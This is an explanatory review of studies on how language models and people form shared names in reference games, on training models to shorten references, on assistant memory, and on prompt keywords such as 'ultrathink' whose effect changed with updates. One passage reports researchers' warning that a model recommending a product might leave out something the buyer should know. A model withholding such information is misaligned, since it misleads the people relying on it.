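| GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | 92% | 71% | 75% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 | 83% | 83% | 75% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 25% | 42% | 50% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | 33% | 50% | 50% | 63% |

Pairs of different models generally did worse than two copies of the same model. Using more words didn't help. The pairs in the last row used about 2,700 words in the first round, twice as many as two copies of GPT-5.2. The individual percentages mean little because there were so few games.

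### Why the two studies disagree about pairs of models

Members of both teams later investigated the disagreement together. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) ran 40 five-round games of the basket task between copies of GPT-5.2 or copies of the newer GPT-5.5, using two kinds of prompt. In one, they asked the director to be concise but informative, as in the first basket study. In the other, adapted from the humanlike prompt in the tangram study, they required one or two words in later rounds and told the director that every character took half a second to reach the partner.

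With the gentler prompt, both models stayed wordy. The blunt prompt cut the number of words by 63% for GPT-5.2 and 76% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 did best, settling on names such as "rect picnic" and "bunny red eye". It used 59 words to name all twelve baskets in the first round and 33 in the last, or just under three per basket. Its accuracy in the last round was 97.5%. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 92.5% in the last round with the blunt prompt, so brevity may have reduced its accuracy somewhat.

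Zeng, Paige and colleagues conclude that the earlier studies disagreed because their prompts differed. This explains the difference in message length, but not in accuracy. In the first tangram experiment, GPT-5 had no special instructions to be brief, and its copies still improved from 56% to 99% accuracy. In the joint study, accuracy was high with both prompts. A gentle prompt therefore can't explain why the original GPT-5.2 pairs became less accurate.

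The joint study had also corrected the original software, which seems a likelier reason. In the first basket study, the picture of the current baskets came before the conversation from earlier rounds in the model's input. The prompt also stated that feedback from previous rounds "shows DIFFERENT baskets", although the baskets were the same ones in a new order. If they had been different, the old names would not have applied. The corrected version put the input in chronological order, stated that the same baskets would return, and advised the model to reuse useful names. It also gave the matcher a clearer record of its progress. Zeng, Paige and colleagues made these changes together, so we can't tell from their results which one mattered.

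Another experiment helps to rule out some simple explanations. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, had 45 pairs of GPT-5 copies play with tangram pieces, at a high level of reasoning. They got 95% of rounds right, but their mistakes were concentrated late in the game. Each increase of one standard deviation in the round number tripled the odds of failure. These are the four designs side by side:

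| | Jones and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues | Zeng, Paige and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures to choose from | 10 tangrams | 18 baskets | 18 baskets | 20 tangram pieces |
| Roles | Alternate | Fixed | Fixed | Alternate |
| Feedback | After each picture | After each set of 12 | After each set of 12 | After each picture |
| Accuracy of model pairs | Rises from 56% to 99% | Falls from 92% to 77% | High | 95% overall, falls late |

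None of the studies varied only feedback or only roles, so the separate effects of the two are untested. Frequent feedback might explain the improvement in the tangram study, because a pair that learns about each mistake at once can correct a name before repeating the same confusion with several baskets. Alternating roles might also help, because each partner learns how its own descriptions come across and hears how the other would put it. However, the pairs in the last column had both advantages and still got worse, while the pairs in the third column had neither and stayed accurate.

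The effect of task size is also hard to isolate. Choosing among 18 similar baskets is harder in one way than choosing among ten figures, but baskets have handles, lids and colors that a model can list. This may be why GPT-5.2 started at 92%, which left little room for improvement, while GPT-5 started at 56% with the tangrams. The joint study shows that a large set of baskets doesn't by itself make accuracy fall, but the large set may still have made the errors in the original software more harmful.

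The effect of reasoning effort has been tested only on a small scale. Zeng and colleagues ran one or two games at each higher setting of GPT-5.2. Final-round accuracy was 92% at low and medium effort and 100% at high effort, compared with 77% in the main experiment. The researchers saw no evidence of common ground, because accuracy went up and down between rounds. But one basket changes accuracy by 8 percentage points, so some fluctuation is unavoidable, and more reasoning may well have prevented part of the decline. It doesn't prevent all of it, since GPT-5 still failed more often in late rounds at a high setting.

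Earlier models did not do well either. Bingham (2026), in *TRACE*, describes a 2025 study in which Zhao and Conwell had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, play a tangram game in pairs. Human pairs had improved from 78% to 96% over six rounds, but the model pairs did not develop conventions to a comparable degree. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The joint study shows that a later model can keep short, stable names with a copy of itself when the prompt requires them. It had no human participants, so no one has retested the collapse with a person as matcher using the corrected software or a newer model.

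### Long messages cost a model nothing

People shorten their messages to save effort. Language models are under no such pressure to shorten a description that already works, and neither were the networks that Chaabouni and colleagues trained without a penalty for length.

This explains the length of the messages well. GPT-5 and its copy kept writing nearly 60 words about figures they almost never got wrong, and models became brief when the prompt explicitly required it. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect from training that rewarded models for short messages as well as for success. A model's long messages may also keep its human partner from shortening theirs. In the tangram study, people wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to other people.

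Message length accounts much less well for the mistakes. With the humanlike prompt, mixed pairs of a person and a language model wrote messages as short as those of human pairs but still chose the wrong figure more often.

People shorten a name once their partner's correct choices suggest that the short version will do, but a prompt to be brief supplies no such evidence. In terms of Hawkins and colleagues' model, the prompt raises *w*, the weight on brevity. If *w* is high enough, a speaker will use one word even when it is likely to mislead. Something like this happened in a few of the joint study's less accurate games, where the director kept a name such as "dark round basket" that could fit more than one basket. Zeng, Paige and colleagues warn that early shortening could do harm when partners see an object differently.

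### Whether the model keeps track of its partner

A pact over a name is useful only if both partners remember it and expect each other to keep to it. Several findings suggest that models are bad at this. GPT-5.2 added new wording to descriptions that had already worked, and GPT-5 with its original prompt was not clearly more likely to keep a name after a success with a person. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), which Zeng, Paige and colleagues cite, describes a puzzle experiment with the older GPT-4.1. People adopted the model's terms more often than it adopted theirs, and the model sometimes kept its assumptions after a person had corrected them.

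Wang and colleagues looked for pacts by comparing real pairs with artificial ones. They created each artificial pair by combining rounds from two real pairs who had never met, matched so that both rounds concerned the same picture at a similar stage of the game. If partners develop their own names, real pairs should share more wording than artificial ones. For people, the odds that a turn contained shared wording were nearly seven times as high in real pairs. GPT-5 showed no clear difference, and about 98% of its turns contained shared wording in both real and artificial pairs.

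High overlap between copies of a model is therefore poor evidence of a pact, since two copies with no common history also produce it. The same doubt applies to the high overlap in the tangram study, but not to the rise in accuracy there. However, the test could easily have missed a small amount of adaptation to the partner. The model's turns were about eight times as long as people's, so nearly every one was bound to contain some shared wording. Both figures were 98%, which left real pairs almost no room to score higher.

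Models can learn one group's names from a good record of its earlier messages. In Tan, Prystawski and colleagues' *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models* (2025), four open-weight models read messages from ten reference games between people and tried to identify each tangram from a set of twelve. Without earlier messages, their accuracy was only slightly above the 8% expected from guessing. It rose to about 80% when they saw the earlier part of the same game, but only to between 30% and 50% when they saw messages from other games, so they had learned that particular group's names and not just how the game worked.

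These models had an easier task than GPT-5, because the prompt gave them the correct answer for every earlier message and they never had to describe anything themselves. Still, they could interpret a group's private names, so they must be able to make some use of a shared history. Models seem to have more trouble using that history when they have to write the descriptions. Even then they don't fail completely, since the humanlike prompt led GPT-5 to keep successful names, although its accuracy with people remained low.

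### Different ways of seeing the figures

Jones and colleagues favor another explanation. Two people who look at a tangram are likely to see something similar in it, or at least to recognize what the other person sees. Two copies of GPT-5 have the same tendencies because they have the same training and prompt. A person and GPT-5 may describe a tangram too differently at first for their descriptions to help each other much. On this view, the ability to form conventions belongs to the pair rather than to each partner separately.

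This would explain why both kinds of matched pair succeeded while the mixed pairs didn't. It also fits the poor results when GPT-5.2 played with Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5, since neither pair included a person. Other studies confirm that people and models tend to see abstract figures differently. *SceneGram* (Junker and Zarrieß, 2025) placed tangrams in different scenes and found that models' descriptions varied less than those of people, who might see the same shape as a crab, a sink or a spaceship. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, how hard a description was for models correlated only weakly with how hard it was for people (0.10 to 0.27 when both read a game in its original order). The correlation between two groups of people was 0.42.

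Some of the difference may arise because GPT-5 is poor at recognizing silhouettes. Bingham tested six models that match text with images by giving them the first message about a tangram from games between people. The best model picked the right tangram out of twelve 39% of the time, compared with about 77% for people. These models are much simpler than GPT-5, so the numbers don't apply to it, but the task is similar to GPT-5's task in the first block.

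The first-block results don't fit this explanation well, however. If copies of GPT-5 see figures in the same way, they should understand each other better from the start than a person and GPT-5 do, but they scored 56% and mixed pairs scored 54%. The copies gained their advantage only in the second block, after some feedback, so they may share a way of learning more than a way of seeing. GPT-5 can look back at the exact wording of a long description, and its copy will probably describe the figure in much the same words the next time. A person is unlikely to remember a 58-word description of triangles. The humanlike prompt removed that burden on memory, but a gap in accuracy remained, so memory can't explain everything either.

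The humanlike prompt made GPT-5 use about as many analogies as people do, but this does not show that people and the model see the same things in the figures. Two partners can both use analogies and still disagree about which figure is the "leaping dancer". A more direct test would give people and models the same short names, without any earlier conversation, and compare the figures they choose.

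The three explanations concern how partners come to share a name, so they don't explain why GPT-5.2 described a cat's head when the target was a basket with a dark handle. Baskets are less open to fanciful comparisons than tangrams, and the person would probably have recognized the right one from an accurate description. A director that loses track of which basket to describe has a more basic problem, and the software corrections may have fixed much of it.

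Differences in how people and models describe a figure can also affect whole groups. In Chen, Liu and colleagues' *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and copies of the model Qwen2.5-VL described a single tangram over 40 rounds, with a new random partner each time. Partners then saw each other's descriptions and a score for how similar they were. At the end, the researchers measured how similar the descriptions were across the whole group:

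| Share of models in the group | Final similarity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.73 |

Groups of people and models agreed least when neither clearly outnumbered the other. When there were few models, the group settled on the kind of description people use, and about 80% of the expressions were analogies. When models made up 75% of the group, analogies fell to 5%, and words like "triangle" and "square" replaced words like "rabbit" and "sit". When models made up at least a third of the group, people moved further toward the models' wording than the models moved toward theirs.

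The game rewarded similar wording without testing whether a description would help anyone find the figure, so it can't show which kind of name works better. In groups that were one third models, Chen and colleagues told the models to hold on to their own wording more firmly, and the final similarity fell by a further 10%. Telling the models to adopt more of their partners' wording made no significant difference to how well the group agreed, but it reduced the models' influence on the group's final wording.

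## Getting language models to form conventions with people

With a suitable prompt, GPT-5 described tangrams much as people do, but Jones and colleagues found that its games with people still went worse than games between two people. Other researchers have tried to teach machines to form conventions. The first method below changes the model during the game to suit one partner. Later methods train the model beforehand to shorten names in any conversation.

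### Following short names and producing them

Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues (2019), in *Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication*, started with a small network that had learned to caption photographs. A person described one of four very similar photographs, and the network picked one and then received the right answer. After every turn, they adjusted the network's weights so that the description fitted the correct photograph better and the other three worse. They also trained it on the noun phrases in the description, such as "two men" and "a bench" from "two men are sitting on a bench", to prepare it for shorter names.

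Over six rounds with 57 people, the network's accuracy rose from 37% to 93% (guessing would give 25%). To check whether people had caused the rise by finding descriptions that suited the network, the researchers gave the same descriptions to a copy that did not learn. Its accuracy stayed only slightly above guessing.

Adapting a network to one person's usage can make it worse at things it could already do. After a game, accuracy on other sets of photographs fell by 10%, but by only 2% when the training included a KL penalty like the one researchers use to limit language drift.

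Large language models can learn a partner's names for things without changing their weights, because the conversation so far is part of their input. Hua and Artzi (2024), in *Talk Less, Interact Better*, tested five models on recorded games between people. When the photographs were shown once, at the start, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus eventually got every answer right. Each photograph kept the same label throughout, though, so a model could match a new message to an old one without looking at the pictures. When the photographs were reshuffled on every turn, GPT-4's accuracy stayed at around 90%.

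The models did worse as speakers. Without special instructions, GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer messages as the game went on. When prompted to be brief, they shortened their messages but kept introducing new words. They settled on stable names only when also prompted to reuse words from their earlier messages and then stick with the result. That instruction works for a game with four recurring pictures, but it would make little sense in most conversations.

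### Learning from television scripts

Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, trained two small open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, to shorten names without such a prompt. The method has four steps:

1. A program searches 2,000 television scripts for things that come up repeatedly, and picks out cases where a later mention is shorter. In a script from the sitcom *Frasier*, "the Seattle Christmas parade" becomes "the parade".
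2. The program turns these cases into pairs of possible next lines. For a later mention, it marks the line with "the parade" as preferred and the one with the full name as rejected. For a first mention it does the reverse, so that the model doesn't use a short name too early. This produced about 11,000 pairs of the first kind and 10,000 of the second.
3. The model learns to write a special marker before anything it is mentioning again. A penalty keeps its other word choices close to those of the original model.
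4. The model trains on the pairs.

The last step compares the probability p(y) that the model now gives a line y with the probability p₀(y) that it gave before:

r(y) = β × log(p(y) / p₀(y))

Training then minimizes

−σ(r(preferred)) + σ(r(rejected))

where β is a constant and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model does better on this measure by making the preferred line more probable than before and the rejected line less probable. A more common objective uses only the difference between the two, so a model can satisfy it while making both lines less probable, as long as the rejected one falls further. That tends to happen when the two lines are nearly identical, as they are here.

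With this objective, the model learns when scriptwriters shorten names, so it depends on their judgment of what the characters and the audience will follow. The objective doesn't measure whether anyone understood the short name.

Hua and colleagues tested the models on two tasks that were not in the training data. The first was a reference game based on the party game Taboo, with words on the cards in place of pictures. The speaker could not use any of these words. It might have to describe a dustpan so that the listener, GPT-4o mini, could tell it from a cleaning bucket, a kitchen broom and a laundry basket. Over six rounds, the trained Gemma shortened its messages by 26%, from 42.1 characters to 31.0, and the trained Llama by 14%, from 48.4 to 41.6. The listener also became more accurate. In one game, Gemma went from describing a kettle as "the metal thing with the handle that you put water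 in" to calling it "the pot", which was enough to identify it.

People ended at 17.3 characters, so the models were still far behind. However, Hua and colleagues excluded 35.5% of the human speakers from this comparison because they kept changing their descriptions, some of them thinking the rules required it. The excluded speakers were wordier and less successful, so the models would look better compared with all the speakers.

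In the second test, the model completed an answer to someone's question about an official document. The answer had to refer to something mentioned earlier, such as an "official registered dealer sign", and GPT-4o judged which of two answers did so more concisely. Across 481 cases, it picked the trained Gemma's answer in 121 and the original Gemma's in 45. For Llama, it picked the trained model's answer in 135 and the original's in 46. Most of the rest were ties. The trained Gemma was at least as concise as a human agent in 79% of the cases that GPT-4o could decide, up from 72% before training. GPT-4o's own answers were at least as concise in 59%. GPT-4o judged only concision, so this test doesn't measure whether the person asking would have understood.

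### Rewarding success and brevity together

*Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* describes a method that checks for understanding and needs no human conversations. Vaduguru and colleagues had two models based on Gemma 3 12B play a game with four images, each of which came up five times. On every turn, the speaker wrote four descriptions of the target, and the listener made a guess from each one. The program marked the shortest description that led to the right guess as preferred over every description that was longer or had failed. It then continued the game with one of the four descriptions, chosen at random. After 500 games with photographs, the researchers trained the speaker on these preferences.

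Suppose all four photographs show kites, and the speaker writes these descriptions of one of them:

| Description | Words | Listener's guess |
|---|---|---|
| "A red kite over a crowded beach" | 7 | Right |
| "The red kite" | 3 | Right |
| "A kite above some people" | 5 | Wrong |
| "Kite" | 1 | Wrong |

The program ranks "the red kite" above the other three descriptions. If only success counted, it would rank both right descriptions above both wrong ones, but the three-word and seven-word descriptions would tie. It would rank "kite" first if only length counted.

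The program never compares a description with those from earlier rounds. Names get shorter because earlier rounds affect which names the listener understands. "Red" alone might fail in the first round but succeed in the fourth, after the listener has seen it in a longer name for the same photograph. The speaker therefore learns to write longer names at first and shorter ones later.

The rule can also favor a risky short name. Suppose the speaker is choosing between a seven-word description that always works and a three-word one that works 60% of the time, and can't predict when the short one will fail. The program ranks the short one higher in 60% of comparisons and the long one higher in the other 40%, so on balance training pushes the speaker toward a name that fails 40% of the time. If a speaker earns 1 point for a success and loses c points per word, the long description is worth 1 −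 7c on average and the short one 0.6 − 3c. The short one is better only if c is more than 0.1, so favoring it amounts to penalizing each word by more than a tenth of the reward for a success.

Vaduguru and colleagues tested the trained speakers with people as listeners, 65 for photographs and 60 for tangrams. Over the game, messages about photographs became 41% shorter while accuracy rose by about 15%. Messages about tangrams became 29% shorter while accuracy rose by 27%. By the fourth time an image came up, people were responding 52% faster for photographs and 35% faster for tangrams. They would have sped up somewhat as they got to know the images, but by the last round they were also faster with the trained speakers than with the comparison models. People who played with photographs still had no clear preference between the speakers.

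Neither half of the rule was enough on its own to produce messages that were both short and effective. A speaker trained only for success was more accurate, but its messages grew 7% longer during the game. A speaker trained only for brevity wrote short messages about photographs, but its listener, GPT-5 mini, did little better than guessing.

The method also assumes that the speaker and the listener want the same thing, as they do in Lewis's game. Vaduguru and colleagues warn that a model recommending a product might communicate its choice efficiently by leaving out something the buyer should know.

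### An artificial vocabulary with a person

In Kouwenhoven and colleagues' experiment with made-up words such as "watopo", Llama 3 70B had no training in forming conventions, but its prompt included a list of names for the pictures. Each learner studied names for 15 of the 27 pictures, then played four rounds with a partner, taking turns naming and guessing. The list helped the model before the game, when it matched names to pictures correctly 97% of the time, compared with 47% for the people who went on to play each other. During the game, the program left the current picture off the list, so the model had to work out a name from its names for similar pictures.

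| | Two people | Two models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Rose from 52% to 80% | Good from the first round, with no later improvement | About 66%, and lowest of the three by the end |
| Different labels, as a share of pictures named | 84% | 62% | Closer to two people |
| Length of labels | Shorter | Longer | Closer to two people |
| Word order | Flexible | More fixed | Flexible |

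The human languages had their own oddities. Some people repeated a label to show how many shapes there were, so "pufepufe" meant two green shapes. Labels built this way would quickly become unwieldy for larger numbers.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that the model was the more flexible partner. This is plausible, but a person supplied half of the labels in each mixed pair, so the pairs' languages would probably have somewhat resembled human ones even if the model had adapted very little. The mixed pairs' success was still rising in the last round, so longer games might have narrowed the gap.

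### Speaking and listening

In most of these tests the model was only a speaker or only a listener, though Kouwenhoven and colleagues' pairs took turns. Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues' network listened to people, and both of the later training methods produced speakers. Someone who works with an assistant needs it to understand the names they give things and to use those names itself.

*Cultural evolution*, in which habits pass between agents, seems to depend on each agent both speaking and listening. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), populations of neural networks played a reference game. When half of the networks always spoke and the other half always listened, they reached 95% success on one set of images without a common language, because the listeners learned each speaker's separate code. When every network did both, the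 population settled on one language. A person who understands a model's short names may similarly be learning the model's code, and the model may not accept short names that the person introduces.

Taking turns is not enough by itself, though. The copies of GPT-5 in Wang and colleagues' game swapped roles after every success and still showed no clear sign of having names specific to their partner. Poelitz and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 with 40 people, half of whom gave the model instructions for a puzzle while the other half followed its instructions. The same pieces came back in four puzzles, but accuracy did not improve significantly. Accuracy was higher when the instruction giver could see the other's progress, so seeing the work may have helped more than the shared history did.

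### Keeping a convention for the next session

The two later methods teach a model to shorten names, but the names exist only in the text of the conversation. If the next conversation doesn't include that text, the model has to start over with long descriptions. Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues' network stored what it learned in its weights, so a program could in principle save a copy for each partner. Assistants with memory more often keep written notes and retrieve the relevant ones later.

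*DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models keep notes of this kind. Its benchmark covers facts about a user and how one particular assistant should work with that user, including procedures and rules the two have arrived at together. One such rule might be that "tidy this up" means "correct the spelling only". The benchmark contains 3,065 series of generated conversations, which nine people checked, and over 61,000 questions.

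When given the right notes, the 20 models answered between 79% and 96% of the questions correctly. When they had to write, update and find the notes themselves, the average fell to 48% for open-weight models and 57% for proprietary ones. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 96% to 70%. The main weakness seems to be writing things down, since on average the models recorded less than a fifth of what the benchmark counted as worth keeping. They were also bad at deleting notes that no longer applied. The best model scored 41 out of 100 on this even when it started with correct notes, so an assistant could easily hold on to a convention that its user has dropped.

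A missing note does less harm if the assistant admits it doesn't know. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to answer 42% of the questions, compared with 12% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This lowered Gemini's score but would give a user the chance to explain.

References to someone's own life can be harder still. In *According to Me*, Mei, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested memory systems on about four years of personal images, videos and emails, with questions that depended on what a reference meant to that person. Accuracy on the hardest set was below 20%.

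A system also has to decide when an expression has become a convention. Ueno (2026), in *Private Etymology*, proposes keeping a history of each private expression, with a status such as proposed, established, contested or retired. Suppose an assistant adds a raccoon emoji to a remark about an unavoidable mishap. If the user later uses the emoji for another mishap, that is evidence of a shared meaning, but the assistant's own repeated use is not.

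Ueno built a small part of this system for the Apple Watch. A language model classifies what happened in the conversation. Ordinary code then adds up fixed scores and accepts a new symbol at 80 points or more. A user's explicit definition earns 55 points and choosing the symbol adds 25, for a total of exactly 80. The assistant's suggestion alone is never enough, whatever its score. The prototype stores only the latest symbol, without its meaning, and Ueno has not yet tested with users whether the full design would help.

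### Newcomers

A short name that saves two partners effort can confuse anyone who joins them. Hua and Artzi measured this by giving GPT-4 the recorded messages one at a time, with no earlier conversation. It identified 87.5% of the photographs from first-round messages and 83.8% from the much shorter last-round ones. Accuracy fell only slightly, probably because a short name for a photograph still describes something visible in it. Names for tangrams depend more on the partners' shared history, so a newcomer's accuracy can fall much further, as it did for Tan and colleagues' models.

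The training on television scripts provides a partial safeguard, because the model learns to use the full name at first mention. But what counts as the first mention depends on the text in the model's context. If a colleague joins halfway through a conversation, "the parade" is already established in that text, even though it is new to the colleague. Neither of the two training studies tested whether a model would go back to the longer name for a newcomer, as the directors in Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's experiment did.

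## Prompt wording that stopped working after an update

A software update can replace the model, or change the program that passes the user's words to it, without the user noticing, so the user types the same words as before. When a newcomer joins two partners, by contrast, the partners can see that someone has arrived and explain their private names for things.

### The word "ultrathink"

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, has a keyword whose effect has changed several times. In April 2025, Anthropic's guide to the program recommended four phrases for making the model reason longer before it answered: "think", "think hard", "think harder" and "ultrathink". The programmer Simon Willison, in *Claude Code*, searched the program's code to find out whether the phrases worked on the model or on the program around it. He found that the program put each message into lowercase and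 looked for certain strings of letters, in this order:

| If the message contained | Reasoning budget |
|---|---|
| "ultrathink", "think harder", "think intensely", "think longer", "think really hard", "think super hard" or "think very hard" | 31,999 tokens |
| "megathink", "think about it", "think a lot", "think deeply", "think hard" or "think more" | 10,000 tokens |
| "think" | 4,000 tokens |

Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The budget was an upper limit, so the model could use less.

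These phrases fail the paraphrase test. "I think the bug is in line 40" got a budget of 4,000 tokens, although the writer was only giving an opinion. "Consider this carefully" got none. "Don't think about it too much" got 10,000 because it contains "think about it". "Think very hard" got 31,999, but "think extremely hard" got only 4,000 because "extremely" wasn't on the list. The code set the budget, so reading the code was enough to determine the result.

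Claude Code also checked the message for exact keywords before the model read the whole sentence. "Consider this carefully" might still have made the model's answer more careful, but it couldn't turn on the extra reasoning. The keyword was specific to Claude Code, so in another program the same model would have read "ultrathink" as an ordinary, if odd, word.

The lower phrases, "think" and "think hard", were the first to lose their special effect, by about November 2025. Guides from that spring still recommended them, and developers kept adding them to prompts. The program passes any phrase it doesn't recognize to the model as ordinary text, without raising an error.

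In January 2026 "ultrathink" stopped working too, but this time anyone who typed it saw a notice, which the Japanese post *七色に光る「ultrathink」を取り戻せ!* ("Take back the rainbow-colored ultrathink!") reproduces: "Ultrathink no longer does anything. Thinking budget is now max by default." According to *ultrathink deprecated*, every request to a supported model now got the old top budget of 31,999 tokens, so typing the keyword made no difference.

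"Ultrathink" had no effect for about seven weeks. By the end of that period, Claude Code was using named effort levels to control how much its newer models reasoned. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default for Claude Opus 4.6 from high to medium for two groups of subscribers. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists this change under version 2.1.68, along with the return of "ultrathink", which now set high effort for the next turn. Anyone who had learned in January that the word did nothing had good reason to stop typing it before it started working again.

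Anthropic told users about the lower default in a dialog in the program. They could opt out, as bcherny, apparently one of the developers, pointed out on Hacker News. Many users still complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the company added startup notices and an effort selector, but most people stayed at medium effort. Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April. The same account describes the return of "ultrathink" as a response to the complaints, although the changelog dates it to the day Anthropic lowered the default. After 7 April, a keyword for high effort would have made no difference to anyone using the restored default.

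The word "ultrathink" gained its present effect on 26 October 2026. According to later entries in Anthropic's *Changelog*, typing it in the terminal now raises the effort level for that turn to "xhigh", one level above high, on Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.1. On 31 October, Anthropic extended this to its VS Code extension and added a way to turn the keyword off. Anthropic's *Model configuration*, the current documentation, says that the program also adds an instruction for the model, and that "think", "think hard" and "think more" are not keywords. On some services that resell the models, such as Amazon Bedrock, "ultrathink" cannot raise the effort level.

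The October update also made it easier to check, before sending a message, whether the program has recognized "ultrathink" as a command. The word appears in rainbow colors as the user types it, but only where it can raise the effort level, and not inside quotation marks or a file path. The 2025 program would have given the top budget to any message that mentioned a file called ultrathink.txt. Before October, the colors could appear even where the word couldn't raise the level.

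### Asking for more thought without a keyword

Other products respond to a request for more reasoning without a fixed list of phrases. Microsoft's *Understand model changes in GPT 5.1+*, a guide for companies that build assistants on Copilot, describes an Auto mode that chooses between a fast model and a reasoning model. With GPT 5.0, Auto mode switched to the reasoning model only if the user explicitly asked for deeper reasoning or the task clearly needed it. With GPT 5.1, it chooses a model and a level of reasoning based on the task and signals in the prompt, and it can choose differently for different parts of one request.

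Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, decides at each step whether to reason further. Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) suggests telling the model to think carefully because the problem is harder than it looks if users want more reasoning, or to prioritize responding quickly if they want less.

In these systems, "consider this carefully" has a fair chance of working as well as "think hard", because the effect depends more on what the words mean. But nobody can look up exactly which requests will get deep reasoning. Willison could find out what "think harder" did by reading a few lines of code, while a user of an automatic router has to judge from the answers. If the company adjusts the router, a request that used to get deep reasoning may just get it less often.

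### Prompts tuned to an older model

A new model can change the effect of a whole prompt, even if no keyword is involved. Developers who build products on a language model give it standing instructions, called a system prompt, and revise them until the results look right. The finished prompt suits that model, much as a Hanabi agent's hints suit the partner it trained with. Upgrading the model is a kind of cross-play, in which an agent plays with a partner it didn't train with.

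When OpenAI introduced GPT-4.1 in 2025, it told developers to expect to revise their prompts. *Using GPT-4.1* explains that the model follows instructions more closely and literally than earlier models, which inferred more about what the user or developer intended. The guide adds that one firm, clear sentence is almost always enough to correct unwanted behavior. A literal model has the safety advantage that Milli and Dragan proved, but a prompt that relied on an earlier model's inferences still loses some of its effect with a more literal one.

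An update can also make a model less literal. Microsoft describes GPT 5.0 as "literal-first" and GPT 5.1 as "intent-first". GPT 5.0 followed steps and formatting exactly and avoided filling in missing information, while GPT 5.1 infers missing steps and may reorganize a plan. After the update, an assistant built for GPT 5.0 may therefore reorder its steps or merge the two tasks in an instruction such as "extract metrics and summarize". A developer may also have numbered some points only to make them easier to read, but the model can take the numbers as a required order.

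Anthropic's advice for Opus 4.7 is more about the model's default behavior than about how literally it follows prompts. Compared with Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 varies the length of its answers more with the difficulty of the task, uses tools such as file search less often, and starts fewer subagents (extra copies of the model that work on part of a task). Anthropic recommends that anyone who relies on the old behavior ask for it explicitly.

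Suppose a team gives Claude Code this prompt every week:

> Check the twelve files in this folder for outdated prices.

With Opus 4.6, suppose the program usually gave each file to its own subagent and reported on every file in a separate paragraph. After the upgrade, the model might read the files itself and briefly report two outdated prices. That is a reasonable response to the prompt. But the team had come to treat each paragraph as evidence that the assistant had checked that file. In the short report, a file with no errors looks just like a file that the assistant skipped. The team could restore what it relied on by writing it down:

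> Check the twelve files in this folder for outdated prices. Use a separate subagent for each file, and start them all in the same turn. List every file in the report, including those with nothing to correct.

It can be hard to tell which way a default has moved. In its advice of 16 April, Anthropic described Opus 4.7 as less wordy by default than Opus 4.6, but later that month, in its account of the quality reports, it described the model as quite verbose compared with its predecessor. Both could be true, for example, if simple answers got shorter while the text between the model's actions got longer. A developer who had read only one description might have corrected the prompt in the wrong direction.

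### Advice that reverses

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* advises against carrying over every instruction from an older prompt. Developers often spelled out each step because earlier models needed the help, but with GPT-5.5 those steps can add noise or make the answers mechanical. The guide recommends describing the result, such as resolving a customer's issue, and then what counts as success. Anthropic similarly advises users of its Fable models to describe the outcome, and says they can usually leave out reminders to check the work.

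Instructions that use words like "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" can outlast the problem they were written to fix. OpenAI's guide notes that older prompts often used these words to control a model's behavior, and recommends keeping them for rules that have no exceptions. A developer may have written "ALWAYS search before answering" because an older model searched too rarely, and assumed that the model would still answer simple arithmetic without searching. A newer model that follows the instruction literally may search every time.

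OpenAI used to recommend the phrase "think step by step" and now discourages it. Its guide for GPT-4.1 suggests ending a prompt with an instruction to think carefully step by step. This made sense because GPT-4.1 did not reason before answering, and the phrase got it to write out a plan. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.6 Sol* lists "think step by step" among the generic instructions to avoid, along with "be brief" and "be thorough". GPT-5.6 reasons by default, so the phrase is redundant.

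Rewriting every prompt at each upgrade would be a mistake, though. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 guide tells developers to run the existing prompt first and change only what demonstrably fails. If they change the model and rewrite the whole prompt at the same time, they can't tell which change caused a new problem.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

The team with the twelve files had a requirement that its prompt didn't mention. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models meet such requirements anyway. It covers three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task, the researchers collected 20 plausible requirements, such as warning travelers about the weather. Some came from published prompts, and a language model proposed others. The researchers kept a requirement if at least one of three people considered it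 important.

They then wrote prompts that each stated ten of the 20 requirements, so that every requirement appeared in some prompts but not others. Either a short program or another language model checked each answer against all 20. The language model's judgments agreed with people's 95.6% of the time.

In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for format requirements, such as starting with a summary, and 22.9% for requirements that apply only in particular circumstances, such as the weather warning. This pattern fits the idea that models fill gaps with habits common to many users. A summary at the top suits almost everyone, but few training prompts would have taught a model when a particular travel company wants a warning.

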